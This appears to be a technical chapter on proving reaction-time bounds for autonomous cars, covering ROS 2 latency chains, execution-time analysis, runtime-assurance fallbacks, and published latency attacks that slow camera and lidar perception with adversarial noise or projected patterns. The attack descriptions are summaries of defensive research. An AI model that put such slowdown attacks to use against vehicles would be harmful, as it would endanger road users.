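A shield can block a forbidden action only if it finishes its check before the action reaches the brakes. Most of the proofs so far assumed that commands arrive on time, for example once a second in the analysis of ACAS Xu. In a car, many programs share the computer, and a sensor reading passes through a chain of them before it affects the braking. Proving that the car reacts before a deadline requires bounding the total delay along that chain.

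Autoware, an open-source driving stack, is a common test case. It runs on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), software that passes messages between programs and determines which piece of code runs next.

### From lidar to brake

The pieces of code that ROS 2 runs are functions known as callbacks. A callback starts when a message arrives, when a timer expires, or when matching messages from several senders have arrived. Yano and Azumi describe Autoware's main callbacks in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) and *Multi-Deadline DAG Scheduling Model for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). Suppose the car in front brakes and a lidar scan shows it slightly closer than before. The information then takes this route:

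1. Localisation works out where the car itself is. A scan matcher produces a position from the lidar points about every 100 milliseconds (ms). A filter fills the gaps, so that the later stages get a position every 20 ms, and it has a 20 ms deadline.
2. Perception runs in parallel. Software on a graphics processor (GPU) detects objects, and a tracker on a 100 ms timer follows them over time.
3. Planning combines the car's position with the tracked objects and chooses a slower trajectory.
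4. Control, on a 30 ms timer, turns the trajectory into a brake command.

The reaction time of this chain is the delay from an event to the first action that takes it into account. The data age is how old the sensor reading behind an action is when the action occurs. *Schedulable Job-Level Dependencies for Cause-Effect Chains via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the maximum data age from the earliest moment the first task could read the sensor and the latest moment the last task could finish. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the maximum reaction time and the maximum data age are equal once the system has warmed up, so one bound covers both.

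The maximum reaction time is the response time $r$ in the full guarantee. Real-time engineers use "response time" more narrowly, for the time from when a single task is due to start until it finishes. Calling this narrower quantity "task response time" avoids confusion.

### How long one task can compute

The worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound on how long a piece of code can run on given hardware. Measurements give only the longest time observed so far. Static analysis calculates a bound from the compiled program. The analyser maps every path through the code, uses a model of the processor to bound the time for each step, and finds the path that takes longest. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* that static analysis requires a program whose paths the analyser can follow and a processor with predictable timing.

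Networks with a fixed structure suit this analysis because they perform the same multiplications and additions for every input. Every loop therefore has a known length, and the sequence of instructions depends on the data almost nowhere. The usual software for running networks is harder to analyze because it adds general-purpose code and needs a full operating system, so Pearce and colleagues wrote a tool that translates a trained network into plain C code.

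The timing analysis was tested on a 24,320-connection network that steers an F1/10 car, a small racing car that navigates a track by lidar and needs a new command every 100 ms. On Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing and running at 50 MHz, the analysis guaranteed a result within 82.83 ms, or about 170 clock cycles per connection. That leaves 17 ms for everything else, such as reading the lidar. Earlier research had used reachability analysis to verify the car's steering, so this is one of the rare tasks with proofs about both behaviour and computing time.

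The guarantee depends on fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions with whole numbers. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose timing is hard to predict on this processor, the bound rose to 3,235 ms. The Airbus researchers Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* that fixed-point arithmetic also keeps the order of additions from affecting the result. This removes one of the differences between proof and hardware that Szász and colleagues exploited.

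Predictable code can be slower on average. On a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, TensorFlow Lite ran the racing network in 0.096 ms on average, and the plain C code took 0.98 ms. But over a million runs, the slowest took 2.27 ms with TensorFlow Lite and 1.40 ms with the C code.

The method also becomes impractical for larger networks. LeNet-5, an early image classifier with 60,000 parameters, has a bound of 752 ms on the same processor. Perception networks in cars have millions of parameters and run on much faster processors, which are far harder to analyze statically. These processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory, so the time an instruction takes depends on what ran before it. Programs that share the main memory also delay one another.

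*FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured how much shared memory slows a perception network on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. One step of the network takes a fixed 4.7 ms to compute. Fetching its data from that memory raised the typical time to 52.5 ms, and when other programs kept the memory busy, the slowest run took 88.7 ms.

They also ran an image network 100,000 times on the same input, so that any variation had to come from the hardware and its software. On the FPGA, the slowest run took about 1.5 times as long as the median. On the Jetson Orin, an embedded computer with a GPU, the ratio reached 4.4, and on one data-centre GPU it reached 23.6. The Orin's maximum latency kept rising the longer they measured. They conclude that GPU latency can be measured but not bounded. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the data-centre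 GPUs ran on shared machines and nobody had configured the GPUs for real-time work.

*Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker, 2024) proposes hardware that avoids the memory problem. Each of its 16 cores works only on its own local memory, and a separate core moves data in and out on a timetable fixed in advance. Adding up the times in the timetable gives a WCET for the whole network. At publication, Kirschner and colleagues had built the main hardware components but had not finished the compiler or measured performance.

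Even on predictable hardware, a network's running time is predictable only if it does a fixed amount of work. Some newer perception networks save time by skipping empty parts of the scene. Que and colleagues found that the running time of one such network varied by 27.5% around its mean, compared with 1.1% for another that also skips empty space but always processes the same number of points. If the work depends on the scene, an attacker may be able to choose inputs that increase it.

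### Adding up the chain

A task also has to wait for the processor. Suppose planning computes for at most 40 ms and shares a core with control, which needs 5 ms every 30 ms and may interrupt planning. In the worst case, control runs just before planning starts and again 30 ms later. Planning then has a task response time of 50 ms, although its WCET is 40 ms.

Data also waits between tasks. If each task runs on its own timer, a new message may arrive just after the next task has read its input. The message then waits for almost a full period $P_i$ until the task runs again, and the task needs up to its task response time $R_i$ to produce a result. The same can happen at every stage, which gives the bound

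$$\text{reaction time} \le \sum_i (P_i + R_i).$$

The table applies it to four tasks with assumed but plausible times.

| Task | Period | Task response time | Largest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar processing | 100 ms | 10 ms | 110 ms |
| Perception | 100 ms | 80 ms | 180 ms |
| Planning | 100 ms | 50 ms | 150 ms |
| Control | 30 ms | 5 ms | 35 ms |
| Whole chain | | 145 ms | 475 ms |

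Every task meets its own deadline by finishing before it is next due, but the car can still take up to 475 ms to react, and the data spends 330 ms of that time waiting. At 108 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in 475 ms. The safe-distance example assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds, which leaves 25 ms for the brakes themselves. If the tracker needs three scans instead of one to recognise that the car in front is braking, the bound rises by 200 ms to 675 ms and exceeds the assumed 0.5 seconds.

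Faster processors reduce only the 145 ms. Engineers can reduce the waiting by running tasks more often or by letting one task trigger the next. If a message from perception triggered planning directly, the sum would no longer include planning's period, and the bound would fall to 375 ms.

The sum is often pessimistic, because the same input can't always meet the worst delay at every stage. Tighter bounds must account for timing anomalies, in which a task that finishes early makes the whole chain slower. Suppose planning normally starts 60 ms into each period, once another task has freed its processor, and perception publishes its result at 55 ms. If the other task finishes early and planning starts at 50 ms, planning misses the new result and uses it only in the next period, about 100 ms later. A test in which every task runs for its full WCET would not reveal this delay.

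*Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) removes these anomalies by fixing in advance which run of each task reads which data. The maximum reaction time it calculates is then exact, because an actual execution can reach it. An earlier method avoided the anomalies by making every task take its full WCET, which made the average reaction much slower.

### What chain models miss in Autoware

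Yano and Azumi (2025) list three features of Autoware that existing chain models for ROS 2 can't represent properly. Some callbacks wait for matching messages from several senders, whereas the models assume one sender per input. Some callbacks take everything in their queue or pick messages by timestamp, instead of reading the queue in order. The data also flows in a loop, because the scan matcher uses the localiser's previous position as its first guess.

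The rules for matching messages can cause long delays. Casini and colleagues describe a ROS 2 option that combines the latest message from each sender. Researchers found a flaw in it that can cause unlimited delay in certain situations, so the response time of a chain affected by the flaw has no finite bound.

Yano and Azumi avoid these difficulties by cutting Autoware's graph wherever data passes through a queue and giving each output of each piece its own deadline. Their scheduler always runs the callback with the most urgent deadline. In 5,000 simulations with seven processor cores and execution times taken from measurements, it met all deadlines more often than two simpler schedulers. But the designer still has to choose the deadlines, and the assumption that the car is safe when every piece meets them comes from experience, so the method does not bound the time from lidar input to braking.

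### Schedulers for ROS 2

ROS 2's default scheduler, the executor, made even simple chains hard to analyse. According to Casini and colleagues, it collects the callbacks that are ready, runs each to completion, and only then looks for new ones. An urgent callback that becomes ready just after a collection has to wait for the whole round. If a callback becomes due twice during a round, it runs only once in the next. In the example above, control might wait 40 ms for planning to finish and so miss its 30 ms deadline, even though it needs only 5 ms to run.

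A newer executor checks for new events after every callback. Researchers have modified it to run the most urgent callback first, which makes it equivalent to a type of scheduler that real-time theory has covered for decades. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS 2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (Bell, Teper and colleagues, 2025) extends this equivalence from simple chains to any graph of callbacks that do not trigger each other in a loop. It proves that the modified executor produces the same schedule as a conventional priority scheduler. The proof covers a single processor core, assumes every callback has a bounded execution time, and needs message queues that deliver the newest message first, which ROS 2 doesn't yet offer as standard. It also does not cover data that callbacks exchange through shared memory.

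Better configuration also reduces delays. One optimiser in the survey by Casini and colleagues chooses the timer periods and decides which programs run together. On the software of an autonomous racing car, it cut the calculated bound on the delay by up to 50.2% and the longest measured delay by 19.8%. Another system, which gives urgent chains priority on the GPU, reduced their delay by up to 91%. These schedulers can keep an urgent task from waiting behind others, but proving a bound on the delay still requires a worst-case execution time (WCET) for each task.

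### Execution times with a probability

Yano and Azumi argued in 2026 that, on the hardware Autoware needs, a single fixed WCET is far too pessimistic, while the longest measured time plus a margin may be too low. A probabilistic WCET instead pairs an execution time with the probability of exceeding it. For example, a task might take more than 80 ms in at most one run in a thousand.

One common method fits a curve to the longest measured times and extends it, but the result depends on where the engineer decides that the "longest times" begin. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, build on an alternative that needs no such choice. For an execution time $X$, a limit $b$ and any $k>0$,

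$$P(X\ge b)\ \le\ \frac{E(X^k)}{b^k},$$

where $E$ is the average over all runs. Suppose a task takes 10 ms in 99% of runs and 40 ms in the rest. With $k=1$, the formula shows only that the chance of a run of 80 ms or more is at most 13%. With $k=4$, the bound falls below 0.09%.

When $k$ is large, rare, very long runs dominate the average of $X^k$ and make the bound loose. Toba and colleagues saw this in measurements of Autoware. For the callback that estimates the car's acceleration, the older method's limit for one run in a thousand was about twice the longest observed time. They replace $X^k$ with functions that level off for large values, so extreme runs count for less.

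The inequality is exact, but engineers can only estimate the average from measurements, which may not include the slowest runs. All the methods that Toba and colleagues compared add a safeguard against this, which matters most for very small probabilities. In tests on artificial data, they used a million samples to estimate time limits that a run would exceed with a probability between one in ten million and one in 10¹⁵. A car needs limits that are exceeded this rarely, because a task that runs ten times a second and exceeds its limit once in a thousand runs does so 36 times an hour.

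The probability also depends on the traffic. Yano and Azumi (2026) object that much of the variation isn't random, because the number of objects in the scene largely determines the workload. They would prefer a model that calculates this part from the scene and treats only the remaining variation as random, but nobody has built one yet. At a crowded junction, many runs in a row may be slow, so the chance of ten late results in succession could be far higher than the product of the individual probabilities.

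### Safety despite missed deadlines

Clusters of missed deadlines are more dangerous than isolated ones. Suppose a car's deviation from its lane halves whenever a command arrives on time and doubles whenever one is late. If one command in a hundred is late and the late ones are evenly spaced, the deviation stays small. If instead ten consecutive commands are late in every thousand, the rate is still 1%, but the deviation grows by a factor of 1,024 over those ten commands.

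A weakly-hard guarantee therefore limits the pattern: a task may miss at most $m$ deadlines in any $K$ consecutive periods. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *SAW*, prove that a system stays safe forever under such a limit. Their tool divides the safe states into small cells, as in the VerticalCAS analysis, and then takes three steps:

1. Compute which cells the system could reach from each one in a single period, both when the command arrives and when it doesn't.
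2. Follow every pattern with at most $m$ misses over $K$ periods, and discard each starting cell from which the system could become unsafe.
3. Discard every cell from which the system could end up in a discarded cell after $K$ periods, and repeat until nothing changes.

The remaining cells work like an invariant set, except that the system may leave them as long as it stays safe and is back in one of them after every $K$ periods.

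In one test, a controller that runs every 0.2 seconds brings a position and a velocity back to zero. The tool took 73 seconds to prove that both stay between −3 and 3 if they start between −1 and 1 and the controller misses at most two deadlines in any five. An earlier method had found no safe starting states. The test systems have only one or two state variables, simple formulas as controllers, and perfect sensors. The model applies no control when a command is late. A car might instead keep its last brake setting, which would need a separate analysis.

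If the same limit allows perception to miss two deadlines in a row, data may wait two more periods, which raises the chain bound from 475 ms to 675 ms.

Que and colleagues instead handle late results with a watchdog. If a new result isn't ready after 100 ms, the watchdog publishes the previous one, adjusted for the car's own movement and marked as stale. In 300,000 test frames, an output always appeared at most 10.2 ms after the deadline. The watchdog limits when an output arrives but not the age of its data, so a pedestrian who first appears in the late frame is missing from the published result. The test also used a lighter workload in place of the actual perception network, which takes about 1.3 seconds per frame on the test chip, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 18 metres.

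### Proofs that allow for delay

Some controllers remain stable however late their commands arrive. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, prove this for certain systems by showing that the network's output always lies between two fixed multiples of its input. For example, let

$$\dot x(t) = -3x(t) + u(t),$$

where $x$ starts positive and the network's command $u(t)$ lies between $x(t-\tau)$ and $2x(t-\tau)$, based on a reading that is $\tau$ seconds old. If $x$ is now at its highest value $M$ of the past $\tau$ seconds, its rate of change is at most $-3M+2M=-M$, so it must fall. The argument works for every $\tau$.

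The method also allows for uncertainty about the machine. It ran far faster than a standard method based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of optimisation, and certified some cases that the standard method could not. But it requires all the variables to stay positive. When every command is delayed, it also requires that the machine would settle down without the network, which a pole balanced on a cart would not do. Emergency braking can't have a guarantee of this kind, because a long enough delay always causes a crash.

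A proof about braking needs a specific limit on the delay, which the chain bound can supply. An engineer can then treat old data as a bounded sensor error, which the methods for bounded perturbations already handle. If the gap to the car in front is closing at up to 10 m/s, a reading that is 475 ms old may be wrong by up to 4.75 metres. The error is much smaller if the controller knows the reading's age and both cars' speeds when it was taken, and corrects for their movement since then. The main uncertainty is then whether the car in front has started to brake. If it has been braking at 8 m/s² since the reading, the gap is 0.9 metres shorter than the corrected estimate after 475 ms, or 1.8 metres shorter if perception has missed two deadlines.

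## Camera and lidar inputs that slow perception down

To bound a car's reaction time, engineers need a limit on how long perception takes, which they often measure in ordinary traffic. A latency attack changes the input to give the software more work, so it finishes late. Suppose a camera image shows one pedestrian, and a faint disturbance makes the detector propose 10,000 extra boxes that a later filter removes. The final list still contains one pedestrian in the right place, but it arrives after the car should have started braking. A monitor that checks only whether the output is correct would not detect the attack.

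Gu, Gao and colleagues warn in their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) that a worst-case execution time derived from ordinary inputs is unsafe once an attacker can influence how much work the software does. Networks with a fixed structure avoid this problem, but several other parts of a perception system don't.

### Where running time depends on the scene

Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for the same car. A filter called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards the others that overlap it too much. It compares boxes in pairs, so $n$ boxes require up to $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 180 million for 19,000.

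A tracker then links the detections across frames. It predicts where each known object should be, compares every prediction with every new detection, and chooses the best overall matching. With $M$ tracks and $N$ detections, this takes $M \times N$ comparisons, and the time needed to choose the matching can grow with the cube of the larger number. The tracker keeps an unmatched track for a while because the object may only be hidden, so false tracks from one frame also create work in later frames.

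In cooperative perception, cars also exchange sensor data by radio. Each car sends a compressed map of its lidar measurements, and the receiver merges the maps before it looks for objects. For a given number of cars, the merging takes a fixed amount of work, but the amount of work in the overlap filter that follows varies.

Early-exit networks save time on easy images by stopping as soon as a prediction reaches a set confidence. The survey describes an attack on a network split between a small device and a cloud server. The attack forced nearly all images through to the server and raised the average delay to about 11 ms on two sets of images. This was 22 times the normal delay for one set but only 1.5 times for the other, because the network rarely stopped early on those images even without the attack. If such a network runs on a single computer, an engineer can easily bound its delay by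 allowing enough time for every layer to run on every image. The attack then removes the time saving but does not cause a missed deadline.

### Measured slowdowns and simulated crashes

In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked the detector and tracker together by adding faint digital noise to recorded video. They assumed the attacker knows the detector's weights but not the tracker's settings. They tested four combinations of detector and tracker on three GPUs. On one GPU, a combination that normally takes about 21 ms per frame took 1,082 ms under attack. The other three took between 0.6 and 4.1 seconds.

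If perception took 1,082 ms in the four-task chain that had a bound of 475 ms, a new frame might wait that long for the current run to end and then another 1,082 ms for its own result. The bound would rise to about 2.5 seconds, and a car at 108 km/h travels 74 metres in that time.

Ma and colleagues added such delays to Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changes lanes, and in the other the car comes to a junction with a stop sign. The car crashed in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the delays from two earlier attacks on the detector alone, and none without an attack. Each combination had only ten runs per scenario, and the simulator received the delays rather than the altered images. The results are good evidence that Apollo can't cope with delays of this size, but weaker evidence that an attacker could cause them on a road.

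SlowTrack also ruins the tracker's output. In a later test that the survey reports, a standard tracking score fell from 57.19 to 1.08, so a monitor that checks whether the tracks are plausible might detect the attack.

In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) projected patterns onto surfaces that the victim's camera sees, assuming that the attacker could mount the projector on a nearby vehicle or a drone. An earlier attempt with printed patches had left the delay at its normal 0.03 seconds. The projected patterns caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds across several perception systems, scenes and computers, without filling the final results with phantom objects. In driving simulators, the attack led to failures such as collisions or ignored stop signs in 97% of cases on average. Muller, Song and colleagues also studied projected attacks, and the survey gives their longest delay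 as 8.1 seconds.

An attacker who controls one car in a cooperative network can slow another car's perception without a projector. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having one car send altered data to another, using simulated lidar recordings and four models for merging the data. On a test vehicle's computer, the models averaged 39 to 51 ms per frame normally and 1.0 to 4.1 seconds under attack.

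A frame counted as a success for the attacker if it took more than 1.5 seconds to process, a threshold taken from research on time to collision. The attack succeeded on every frame with one model, on at least 96% of frames with two others, and on 15% with the fourth. On a much faster GPU, it still succeeded on nearly every frame with the first model, but on about 1% or fewer with the rest. The vehicle's computer processed recorded data in these tests, so they don't show how a moving car would react.

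A defence against false data made the delay worse. It runs perception repeatedly to find the car sending it, which restored much of the lost accuracy. But every run was slow, so for one model the added delay grew from 81 to 778 times the normal processing time. Wang and colleagues point out that jamming the radio link would do less harm, because the car would go back to its own sensors. A car could keep a similar fallback by always running a separate perception system on its own sensors and using shared data only when the merged result is ready in time. The two systems would need separate processors, or the attack could slow both.

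### How much depends on hardware and settings

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) doubt that attacks on the overlap filter matter in practice, although two of them also co-wrote *CP-FREEZER*. They tested four published attacks on 15 models from YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and could not reproduce the claimed slowdowns. An attack designed for one model did not work on other versions or sizes, so an attacker would have to know the version and size of the model the car uses.

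The filter's running time also depends on the maximum number of boxes a model passes to it. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 and YOLOv8 at most 8,000, which need only about a tenth as many comparisons. On GPUs, neither model could produce enough boxes to make the filter exceed time limits of 100 to 500 ms. On an ordinary processor, the filter could take 2 seconds to process YOLOv5's boxes and less than half a second to process YOLOv8's. According to the survey, these conclusions come from timing the filter on artificial boxes, and Monteuuis and colleagues did not time every attack on every computer. The conclusions also do not cover the tracker, which SlowTrack and SlowPerception mainly target.

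Some newer detectors have no overlap filter. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them (YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR) on a Jetson Orin computer by adding a fixed perturbation to every frame of recorded driving video. The detectors' running time changed by at most 1%, but they reported more objects, which slowed the tracker. The table shows how much longer detection and tracking took together, and how many frames missed a 33 ms deadline. The small perturbation changed each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, and the large one by at most 32/255.

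| Detector and tracker | Small perturbation | Missed | Large perturbation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| YOLO26, OC-SORT | 1.37× | 0% | 5.09× | 72% |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |
| RT-DETR, OC-SORT | 1.11× | 0% | 2.19× | 78% |

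The small perturbation, which is hard to see, caused no missed deadlines in these combinations. Gu and colleagues call the large one a stress test. Another combination, RT-DETR with a tracker that also corrects for camera motion, was too slow even when the attack had little effect. It missed 70% of its deadlines under a perturbation of 4/255, which slowed it by only 1%.

### Capping the work that enters a stage

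Training can make a detector harder to slow down. *Can't Slow me Down*, which the survey covers, brought a detector under attack back up from 13 to 43 frames per second, but a new attack might still succeed. Wang and colleagues retrained models against their own attack. Most of the models stopped detecting anything useful, and the one that still worked had an added delay of 18.7 times its normal processing time.

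A proof needs a limit that holds for every input, and a cap on the amount of work can provide one. An entry cap limits how many items go into a stage, and an exit cap limits how many results come out. If 19,000 boxes reach the overlap filter, an entry cap of 1,000 means the filter makes at most 499,500 comparisons. With an exit cap of 300, common software still makes all the comparisons and then keeps only the first 300 results.

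One defence that Monteuuis and colleagues tested was an exit cap. Lowering the maximum number of detections from 300 to 10 cut the number of boxes leaving the filter from 152–300 to 6–8. The cap limits how many detections the tracker receives in each frame but, as the survey notes, this result does not show that the filter ran faster.

The tracker needs a second cap because it keeps objects from earlier frames. Suppose it accepts 300 detections per frame and deletes any track that has had no match for 30 frames. Each remaining track must have started from or matched a detection in the last 30 frames, and each detection can start or renew only one track, so the tracker can hold up to 300 × 30 = 9,000 tracks. Comparing them with 300 new detections takes 2.7 million comparisons per frame. An actual attack may not reach this bound, since many trackers require several consecutive detections before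 accepting a new object, but a proof has to allow for it.

The survey describes the TrackShield defence, which caps the number of tracks and detections that enter each round of matching. On a Jetson Orin, SlowTrack had raised the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 ms, and the caps alone reduced it to 12.62 ms. Deleting likely phantom tracks as well cut it to 6.27 ms. With a different tracker, the caps came too late, because that tracker first compares the appearance of all detected objects, which took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

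An engineer can work backwards from the deadline to choose the caps. Suppose an analysis has shown that tracking takes at most 2 ms plus 1 microsecond per comparison, and the deadline leaves 10 ms for it. The caps must then satisfy

$$2\text{ ms} + 0.001\text{ ms}\times M N \le 10\text{ ms},$$

so $MN$ can be at most 8,000. If only the detections have a cap and tracks last $R$ frames, $M$ can reach $RN$, which means that $RN^2$ must stay within 8,000. With $R = 30$, the tracker can accept only 16 detections per frame. With $R = 5$ it can accept 40, but at 30 frames per second it would forget a pedestrian who disappears behind a van for more than a sixth of a second. A direct cap of 200 tracks also allows 40 detections without shortening the memory, although the tracker must then delete some tracks when it is full. A complete calculation would also include the matching step and a proven time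 limit for each comparison on the car's hardware.

A cap on detections can remove real objects. If 60 pedestrians cross in front of a car that accepts 40 detections, at least 20 of them never reach the tracker. If the software keeps the detections with the highest confidence, the missing pedestrians will often be distant or partly hidden. An attacker who knows the cap could create phantom objects that score higher than real people. *Overload* (2023), which presents one of the attacks that Monteuuis and colleagues tested, warned that a strict limit could make a model ignore some objects.

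Gu and colleagues measured this tradeoff for RT-DETR, which output an average of 22.8 detections per frame without an attack. A cap of 10 reduced the attack's slowdown from 8% to 1%, but kept only 42% of the ordinary detections. A cap of 20 kept 70% and reduced the slowdown to 6%. They counted detections without checking which were correct, so the effect on safety is unknown.

With such a cap, a proof that perception finishes on time no longer supports the assumption that it reports every pedestrian. But the software can record each time it drops a detection, and the specification could require the car to slow down whenever that happens, whether the cause is an attack or a real crowd.

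### When a slow component makes the system fail

A large slowdown in one stage may hardly affect the whole system. Let $T$ be the normal time for the whole pipeline, $f$ the share of that time spent in the attacked stage, and $A$ the factor by which the attack slows that stage. If the stages run one after another, the whole pipeline takes $1+f(A-1)$ times as long. It misses a deadline $D$ only if

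$$A > 1+\frac{D/T-1}{f}.$$

If a pipeline normally takes 20 ms and has a 33 ms deadline, an attack that slows only tracking must add more than 13 ms to cause a miss. That requires slowing tracking almost 12-fold if it normally takes 6% of the running time, but only about 2.3-fold if it takes half. In the SlowTrack experiments, tracking slowed by a factor of about 454 on average and the whole pipeline by about 28, which is consistent with tracking normally taking roughly 6% of the running time.

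When the detector and the tracker work on successive frames at the same time, a slower tracker delays each result but doesn't reduce the frame rate until it takes longer than the detector.

In the TrackFlood table, the large perturbation made YOLO26 with ByteTrack 3.1 times slower, but it missed no deadlines. RT-DETR with ByteTrack became only 1.9 times slower but missed 26% of its deadlines. Slack, the spare time before the deadline, explains the difference. Under the weakest perturbation, 99% of frames finished within 6 ms with YOLO26 and within 19 ms with RT-DETR, so YOLO26 had much more slack.

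Small delays can also build up. Suppose a frame arrives every 33.3 ms but takes 50 ms to process. If the software queues every frame, it falls behind by 16.7 ms each time, and after 60 frames its results are a second late. Skipping to the newest frame stops the backlog from growing, but the car never processes some of its images. A long attack also undermines weakly-hard guarantees, which allow only a few missed deadlines in any period. If the attacker can make every frame late, a proof can't rely on that limit unless the caps enforce it.

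The outcome depends on what the car does when a perception result arrives late. In the SlowTrack simulations, Apollo kept driving and usually crashed. According to the survey, a similar delay could cause a loss of service instead of a collision if the car were designed to make a safe stop. As with the drone's safety filter, an attacker could then force a stop, which is itself dangerous on a motorway.

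## Verified fallback controllers for learned control

A car that makes a safe stop whenever perception is late has two controllers, one for driving and one for stopping. The Simplex architecture generalizes this arrangement. A learned controller runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple verified controller (the fallback) while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

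Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The proof covers only the monitor and the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the fallback only has to keep the system safe, not do the learned controller's job. For some vehicles, "brake until stationary" is therefore enough.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

The safe set contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet, though no controller can prevent the crash. The recoverable set contains the safe states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls confusing the two sets a common error,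 because a monitor that waits for the edge of the safe set may switch to the fallback too late.

The trigger set is smaller still. The learned controller stays in control while the state is inside this set, and the monitor switches to the fallback once the state is outside. The gap between its edge and the edge of the recoverable set must be wide enough to cover everything that can happen before the fallback acts.

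Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, worked out when to switch controllers on a small simulated rover. The rover drives at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from full speed. It must stay 0.2 metres away from obstacles, and another centimetre allows for anything that sticks out between the beams of its 32 distance sensors. At full speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor simulates the learned controller's next command and switches to the fallback controller if the command would take the rover out of the recoverable set. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which stops the two controllers from alternating constantly.

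For more complicated machines, there may be no known formula for the recoverable set. The monitor can instead check at runtime whether the fallback could still reach a state known to be safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses such checks to avoid verifying the fallback in advance. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the fallback fails to find a new safe plan, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. Even a neural network can therefore serve as the fallback.

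### How delay and sensor error shrink the trigger set

Let $x$ be the difference between a radio cell's load and its target, and let the cell be safe while $|x|\le 2$. Without control, the deviation grows by 10% per step:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

The learned controller's command $u$ can be at most 0.05 in either direction, and the fallback's at most 0.15. The fallback can reduce the deviation only if its command is larger than the growth of $0.1|x|$, so $|x|$ must be below 1.5. A deviation of 1.6 is still safe, but even with the fallback at full strength it grows to $1.1\times1.6-0.15=1.61$ at the next step and passes 2 after 17 steps.

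Suppose that two steps pass between the last reading that did not trip the switch and the fallback's first action. In the worst case, the learned controller pushes outwards at full strength during both steps. The state must still be recoverable afterwards:

$$1.1\,(1.1x+0.05)+0.05 = 1.21x+0.105 \le 1.5$$

This gives $x\le1.15$. If readings may be wrong by 0.1, a reading of 1.05 could mean a true deviation of 1.15, so the trigger must be at about 1.05. For a delay of $n$ steps and a reading error of $e$, the same calculation gives

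$$\text{trigger} = \frac{2}{1.1^{\,n}} - 0.5 - e.$$

| Delay | Exact readings | Error up to 0.1 | Error up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 1 step | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 2 steps | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 5 steps | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 10 steps | 0.27 | 0.17 | none |

With a delay of 15 steps, no trigger works even if the readings are exact, because the learned controller could push the deviation from zero past 1.5 before the fallback acted. The delay in this formula must be a proven upper bound, so the guarantee depends on the execution-time analysis of the monitor and the fallback.

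*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut: shrinking the recoverable set by the largest possible change in one time step. In the example that change is 0.2, so the trigger would be at 1.3. This trigger is safe when readings are exact and the delay is one step, but it comes too late when the delay is two steps.

### Collision avoidance on the F-16

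The strongest evidence from real use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the pilot is the unverified controller. The system predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

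Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

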